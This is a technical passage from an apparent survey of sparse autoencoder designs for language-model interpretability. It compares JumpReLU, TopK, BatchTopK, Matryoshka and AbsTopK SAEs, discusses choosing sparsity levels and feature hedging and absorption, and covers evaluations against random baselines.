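With JumpReLU, L0 again depends on λ, so reaching a particular value takes trial and error. To get L0 values near 16, 32 and 64 on GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. On Gemma 2 2B they needed 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001.

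BatchTopK directly sets the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary between inputs. For a batch of n inputs, it pools all the pre-activations and keeps the n × k largest. An input with several strong latents can therefore use more than k, while others use fewer.

The following example compares the designs on two inputs. The first has pre-activations (3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, −1.0), with one strong latent. The second has (1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.6), with three fairly strong ones.

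| Activation function | Code for first input | Code for second input | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | (1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | 4.5 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.5 | (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.4, 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
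| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

TopK keeps a weak value of 0.4 for the first input and drops 0.9 from the second. If the dictionary directions are at right angles, keeping 0.4 reduces the squared error by 0.16, while dropping 0.9 increases it by 0.81. JumpReLU and BatchTopK give the same codes here, although JumpReLU would normally have a different threshold for each latent.

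BatchTopK's code for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches and use the average as a single threshold for all latents. This makes the finished SAE a JumpReLU SAE.

In a trained BatchTopK SAE, some inputs had only one active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the special token that marks the start of a text, which contains little information. BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU preserved the language model's predictions better except at the lowest L0 tested. These SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion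 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments, and JumpReLU may need more than 1 billion for its thresholds to settle.

### Anthropic's replication and revised recipe

In June 2024, Anthropic tested whether the new designs produced worse latents, as its earlier tanh penalty had seemed to do. TopK and Gated SAEs performed similarly to each other, and both had a much lower error than L1 SAEs at a given L0. But they distributed activity differently across their latents:

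| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of inputs | Latents active on over 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Even at about half the L0, TopK had four times as many latents above 1% as the L1 SAE.

Anthropic then rated 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE they came from, and found no discernible difference between the designs. It checked the most frequent latents separately because they contribute more than average to the reconstruction. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. Frequent latents were less of a concern at k = 20, and TopK's lower error makes such a small k practical. Anthropic concluded that its tanh penalty might have been less harmful than it had thought, at least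 for large, very sparse SAEs.

The penalty returned in the recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025, this time with JumpReLU. If the decoder columns have length 1, the sparsity term is

λ Σ tanh(4f_i).

A latent with a value of 0.1 contributes 0.38 to the sum, one with a value of 0.5 contributes 0.96, and one with a value of 1 contributes almost exactly 1. The sum is therefore close to a count of the active latents, except when some are only weakly active.

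The recipe differs from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' version in several other ways:

- The estimated gradient through the jump reaches all the SAE's parameters, so the sparsity penalty can also change the encoder weights.
- The bandwidth is 2 instead of 0.001. Part of the difference comes from the scale of the inputs, which have an average length of √n here and about 1 in the DeepMind work. For vectors with 4,096 entries, Anthropic's bandwidth is still about 30 times wider relative to the input.
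- A second, very small penalty applies to silent latents and grows with the gap between a latent's threshold and its value. Training can reduce it by lowering the threshold, which makes the latent more likely to fire. Anthropic found this extremely helpful against dead latents.
- The starting encoder biases come from a sample of the data. In an SAE with m latents, each bias makes its latent fire on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, so about 10,000 latents fire on each input at first. With a million latents, each one fires on 1% of inputs.

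So many latents are active at the start that nearly all of them get a gradient. The penalty then rises gradually throughout training. Anthropic did not test each of these choices separately.

### When JumpReLU fails to become sparse

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that if the bandwidth is too small, the gradient estimates become so noisy that the thresholds don't train at all, and the SAE never becomes sparse. If it is too large, the SAE has good sparsity but reconstructs its inputs less accurately. They chose a bandwidth of 0.001 after tests on several layers, with the inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

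A setting that works for one model may not work for another. In the earlier experiments on AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had ten times the intended L0. The cause is unclear, but an unsuitable bandwidth is one possibility.

In *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source library SAELens, Decode Research suggests a larger bandwidth and perhaps a higher starting threshold if L0 doesn't fall with the original JumpReLU loss. It also recommends training on at least 2 billion tokens, and describes Anthropic's tanh version as easier to train.

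Another approach is to penalise the distance from a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the term

λ(‖f‖₀/L0_target − 1)²,

which makes JumpReLU almost as easy to control as TopK when its thresholds train properly.

### Public releases and toolkits

Gemma Scope was the largest early release of JumpReLU SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. They published over 2,000, counting the versions with different sparsity levels. The work took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

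These SAEs keep the pre-encoder bias during training. Afterwards, Lieberum and colleagues absorb it into the encoder bias, which leaves the code unchanged. Someone who downloads one of these SAEs therefore sees no centring step, even though it was trained with one.

The learned thresholds seem to rise from early to late layers of Gemma 2 2B, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The rise may be partly due to longer activation vectors in later layers, since the published SAEs work on unscaled activations.

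Google DeepMind released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The researchers again use JumpReLU with a pre-encoder bias that they absorb after training. Their main sparsity penalty grows with the squared difference between the L0 and a target value. A second penalty applies to latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. If some of these latents tracked real properties of the model, as Sun and colleagues' results suggest, the SAE has to represent those properties in another way.

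Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, which adds reconstruction losses for nested parts of the dictionary. For example, separate losses may train the first 4,096 latents, the first 8,192 and all 16,384 to reconstruct the input. The smallest group has to cover general features because its reconstruction excludes the later, more specific latents. This should reduce feature absorption.

In SAELens, Decode Research labels BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs as state of the art. It labels L1, TopK and Gated SAEs as legacy designs, but recommends the L1 SAE as a good starting point for understanding the method. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (late 2026) compares the first three designs, using a target L0 for JumpReLU, and also includes the standard ReLU SAE.

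Of the three choices in the 2023 recipe, only the L1 penalty has disappeared from all the newer designs:

| Design | ReLU | Centring | What replaces L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Gao and colleagues | Kept, but almost redundant | Learned bias, starting at the geometric median | Fixed count for each input |
| BatchTopK, recent versions | Kept before selection | Learned bias | Fixed average count |
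| JumpReLU, Gemma Scope | Replaced by a thresholded version | Learned bias, absorbed after training | L0 penalty |
| JumpReLU, Anthropic 2025 | Replaced by a thresholded version | None, but data-based encoder biases | tanh penalty |

Bussmann and colleagues' original equations for BatchTopK don't include centring, but *Sparse but Wrong* and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtract the decoder bias from the input. Other papers, such as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), start the bias of their TopK SAEs at the geometric median, as Gao and colleagues did.

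### Comparisons on SAEBench

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own designs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The main results come from the largest SAEs, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

For the share of the language model's performance that the SAE preserves, the order at an L0 below 100 was:

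1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka BatchTopK
6. P-annealing, which keeps a ReLU but gradually changes the L1 penalty into one with an exponent below 1
7. ReLU with L1

Between 100 and 500, the first five performed about equally well, while p-annealing and the L1 SAE still did worse. The choice of activation function therefore matters most when the code has to be very sparse.

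The L1 SAE also did worse than all the others on feature absorption and on three tests of whether latents separate different concepts. One of these tests changes a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. But with an L0 above 200, the L1 SAE scored best at identifying a known concept from a single latent, though all the scores on this test were close. It was comparable to the others at removing unwanted knowledge from the model.

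Matryoshka BatchTopK did best on five of the eight measures, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200, although its reconstruction was middling. It uses the same activation function as BatchTopK, so its advantage must come from the nested losses. This suggests that replacing L1 solves only some of the problems with SAE dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka's advantage on one of the separation tests did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

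The newer designs can still produce dead latents. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs, and especially Matryoshka ones, had more dead latents when L0 was as low as 15, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as live.

### Codes with negative values

All the designs above keep the code non-negative, as the original ReLU did. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this constraint splits concepts with two opposite sides, such as male and female, between two latents.

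ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK can each be derived by taking a single step of a method similar to ISTA on the sparse coding problem. An L1 penalty leads to a ReLU with a lowered bias, an L0 penalty to JumpReLU, and a limit on the number of active latents to TopK. In each case, the code is non-negative only because the problem separately requires it. Dropping that requirement from the TopK problem gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero and preserves their signs. With k = 2, AbsTopK turns the pre-activations (1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −1.2) into (1.4, 0, 0, −1.2), whereas TopK would give (1.4, 0.9, 0, 0).

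In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Across four language models, AbsTopK usually had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at the same L0.

They also used latents to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to about 75 with the other two. A simpler method, which needs labelled examples and takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, scored 80.6 on HarmBench and 75.8 on MMLU.

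Part of the improvement in reconstruction may come from a larger effective dictionary. An AbsTopK SAE with m latents produces the same reconstructions as a TopK SAE with 2m latents arranged in opposite pairs, so at an equal number of latents, AbsTopK has twice as many directions available. Using one latent for two opposite directions is efficient if many concepts have two sides, as the paired latents that Sun and colleagues found might suggest. But nothing in the training requires the positive and negative sides of a latent to have related meanings, so one latent could represent two unrelated features.

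The reconstruction results are also less informative about JumpReLU than about TopK, because Zhu and colleagues varied the sparsity of their JumpReLU SAEs by adjusting the threshold by hand. They did not compare AbsTopK with a JumpReLU SAE that had learned its thresholds for each level of sparsity.

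## How sparse the code should be, and what sparsity scores miss

From 2023, researchers usually compared SAE designs by training each one at several levels of sparsity and plotting a measure of accuracy, such as loss recovered or the share of variance explained, against L0. They counted a design with a higher curve as better because it reconstructs its inputs more accurately with the same number of active latents. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs became well regarded partly because of these comparisons.

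This comparison assumes that users can freely choose L0, giving up some accuracy for a sparser code, and that a higher curve means better latents. Anthropic's tanh penalty had already cast doubt on the second assumption in early 2024, and later tests on artificial data gave reasons to doubt both.

One such test comes from *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial data contain 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of the five designs compared, matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance. They choose latents one at a time, each the best fit to the part of the input still unexplained. But their latents matched the true features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, they explained even more of the variance while their latents got worse, because they were using accidental overlaps to reconstruct the input. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction.

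### Why reconstruction rewards mixed latents

Chanin and colleagues studied the simplest case of this problem, an SAE with one latent and data with two features at right angles. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs. When feature 2 occurred independently of feature 1, the latent learned only feature 1. When feature 2 occurred in a fifth of the inputs containing feature 1 and in no others, the latent's direction also included feature 2, at about a quarter of the strength of feature 1.

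A short calculation shows why. Out of 100 inputs, 20 contain only feature 1 and 5 contain both. If every feature has strength 1 and the latent always takes its best value, the squared errors without biases are:

| Latent's direction | Feature 1 alone | Both features | Total for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (0.97, 0.23) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 3.8 |

The mixed direction is slightly wrong on every input but has a lower total error. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent learns a negative component of the second. Raising the L1 penalty prevented the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and each could occur alone, because a mixed latent then fires more often, which the penalty discourages.

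To look for hedging in a language model, they trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B, then added one more latent and continued training. The new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets, and had apparently included part of the missing feature. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still detected some in SAEs with 65,536.

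### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features each took on some of the fifth feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative amount of it.

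In a language model, this could affect nearly every latent, because most concepts are correlated with some concepts and rarely occur with many others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

They repeated the experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct, while at 5 all were affected. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, so a researcher who chose between these SAEs by their curves would reject the correct dictionary.

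The L0 at the start of training matters too. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered. This may be another advantage of introducing a sparsity penalty gradually, since the code then starts dense and becomes sparser.

### Searching for the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require it. Their method has four steps:

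1. Subtract the decoder bias from each input in a batch, and take the dot product of the result with every dictionary direction.
2. Pool all the dot products from the batch and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Choose a number n well above any plausible L0, and read off the value at position n times the batch size.
4. Repeat this for SAEs trained with different L0s, and look for the L0 that gives the lowest value.

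If the dictionary is clean, most directions have a dot product close to zero with a given input, so the measure should also be close to zero. For example, the input (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 0 with the clean directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the second direction is instead (0.3, 0.95), its dot product rises to 0.3. On the data with 50 features, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. To check the measure, they used more than 100 classification tasks in which a simple classifier uses only a few latents as input. On layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classification was best around the same point. On layer 12 of Gemma, the best L0 range was 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they concluded that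 most SAEs in use are too sparse.

There is stronger evidence for a problem at low L0 than for any exact target. On layer 5 of Gemma, the measure was almost flat above an L0 of 200 and reached its minimum somewhere in that range, so the researchers relied on the bend in the curve. The tests covered only three layers in two small models, while the public SAEs cover many others. A single L0 may also be wrong in principle. At an L0 of 750, some latents on layer 12 seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, which suggests that the best firing rate differs between latents.

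The right L0 doesn't guarantee the right features either. The artificial features in "Sparse but Wrong" were all at right angles, so they didn't overlap as features in superposition do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave their SAEs the matching size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

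This test is unusually crowded. The compressed-sensing quantity K log(N/K) is about 102 here, slightly more than the number of dimensions. For the GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier, it was 220 in 768 dimensions. But crowding alone doesn't explain why the other designs failed, because TopK succeeded when the features were equally common.

### Features that disappear into other latents

A sparsity constraint can also distort latents when every feature has a latent of its own. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues examined how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word. One latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

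The direction of the "short" latent contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Turning it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than turning off any other latent. After the "starts with S" part was removed from its direction, turning it off had no significant effect.

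This is feature absorption, as in the earlier example of algebra and mathematics. It resembles hedging, but the causes differ, and a change in the number of latents affects them in opposite ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity constraint |
| Features affected | Any correlated features | A general feature and a special case of it |
| Effect | A latent includes part of a feature that lacks its own latent | The general latent stays off when the specific one fires |
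| Gets worse with | Fewer latents | More latents |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and it became more common as L0 fell. First-letter latents missed many words in sparser SAEs and fired on too many in denser ones. The best balance was at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, well below the 200 that "Sparse but Wrong" suggests. The two tests differ, since this one measures how well a single latent identifies a letter. The best L0 also varied from letter to letter, and the researchers warn against inferring an ideal value from these results.

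### How Matryoshka training responds

In Matryoshka training, if the smallest nested group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, leaving "starts with S" off on the word "short" would increase that group's reconstruction error. This reduces absorption, but the group is itself a narrow SAE, so it is more prone to hedging.

Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave each nested reconstruction its own weight in the loss. On artificial data with one general feature and three special cases, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction made the two effects nearly cancel.

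On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each group's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's. This improved several scores compared with both equal weights and no nesting, and absorption stayed low. Scores on one test of whether latents separate concepts were better with larger weights on the inner groups, and they could not explain why. They don't expect a single set of weights to suit every feature.

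Results for Matryoshka SAEs also depend on the test. When Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the data from "SynthSAEBench", Matryoshka came last. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. Matryoshka had ranked first in the original benchmark, which used different training settings and a different score, and did not include TopK in its main comparison.

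### Activation functions as projections

The arrangement of the features may also decide which activation function works best. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe activation functions in terms of projection, which replaces a point with the nearest point in a chosen set:

- ReLU projects the pre-activations onto the set of vectors with no negative entries.
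- TopK projects them onto the set of vectors with no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones.
- JumpReLU is a sum of two parts. With a threshold θ, it equals ReLU(z − θ) plus θ times a step function that is 1 when z is above θ and 0 otherwise. The step function is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, after a shift of ½.

For the pre-activations (1.4, 0.9, −0.5), ReLU gives (1.4, 0.9, 0). TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 both give (1.4, 0, 0). In JumpReLU, the 1.4 is the 0.4 above the threshold plus the threshold of 1.

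These sets determine where in the input space a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only when its activation is among the k largest, and the region where it fires depends mainly on the angle of the input. TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

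Hindupur and colleagues tested the first difference with clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate the outer clusters from the rest, but not the inner ones. They used the F1 score to measure how well individual latents identified a cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU reached a perfect 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK scored about the same on both, but not very high.

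For the second difference, they placed five clusters in 128 dimensions, with the clusters varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them. This is another reason to let the number of active latents vary between inputs.

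They also designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both cases. Each latent responds to how close the input is to a learned point, and the latents' values always add to 1. SpaDE had a perfect F1 score on both kinds of cluster in the plane, and its best latents identified parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

However, these concepts were mutually exclusive, with each point belonging to one cluster, so the test can't show how well SpaDE would separate features in superposition. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting an SAE to its data, not as the best design for every case.

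### Interpretable codes from random networks

If an SAE's latents reflect what a language model has learned, they should look less meaningful when the model's weights are random. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 with their one-layer model, and automated interpretability scores clearly distinguished the trained model from one with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison of trained and random weights on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the activations. They scored 100 latents from each SAE by how well automated descriptions predicted their activity. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest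 models, but similarly in the larger models.

As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the latents in random models depend on regularities in the text. If an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse code z. A random network could therefore preserve sparse structure from the text that an SAE can find.

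The latents did differ in a way that the scores missed. In random models, they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs have found learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models. They also note an earlier study of chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

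### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues prevented parts of the SAE from learning and left the language model intact. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the table, the probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent, and chance is 0.5. The editing score comes from SAEBench's fact-editing test, described earlier.

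| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose decoder was kept close to its starting values also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

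Saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs overstates how well the baselines did, because it takes the best baseline for each test and no single baseline was best on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The most successful baseline was also only partly random, because training could change its decoder directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A direction of length 1 can meet that limit with a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the learned part can be no longer than 0.31. The probing and editing scores then fell to 0.64 and 0.68, which are still fairly high, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the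 looser limit.

Interpretability scores measure when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and it was trained in both decoder baselines. The SAE with a random encoder is therefore the stricter test of these scores, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

A different check is to train two SAEs on the same data from different random starts and pair up their most similar latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that the two share only some of their latents, and the shared fraction tends to be lower for larger SAEs and larger language models. A latent found in only one SAE could still correspond to something real, but it can't belong to a unique list of the model's features.

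### The case for sparse codes in practice

Most of these critics still regard sparsity as useful. Even at an L0 of 200, an SAE with 32,768 latents has only 0.6% of them active. "Sparse but Wrong" also found signs of heavy mixing at an L0 of 2,000, so it supports a moderately denser code. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the results on each test.

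SAEs can also be useful without recovering a model's features exactly. In Zhu and colleagues' steering experiments, SAE latents did about as well as a method that needed labelled examples. When labels are available, though, simpler methods often identify concepts better. On the artificial data of "SynthSAEBench", ordinary classifiers trained with labels had an average F1 score of 0.97, while the latents of the best SAEs reached about 0.88. Chanin and colleagues still see promise in SAEs because they need no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for.
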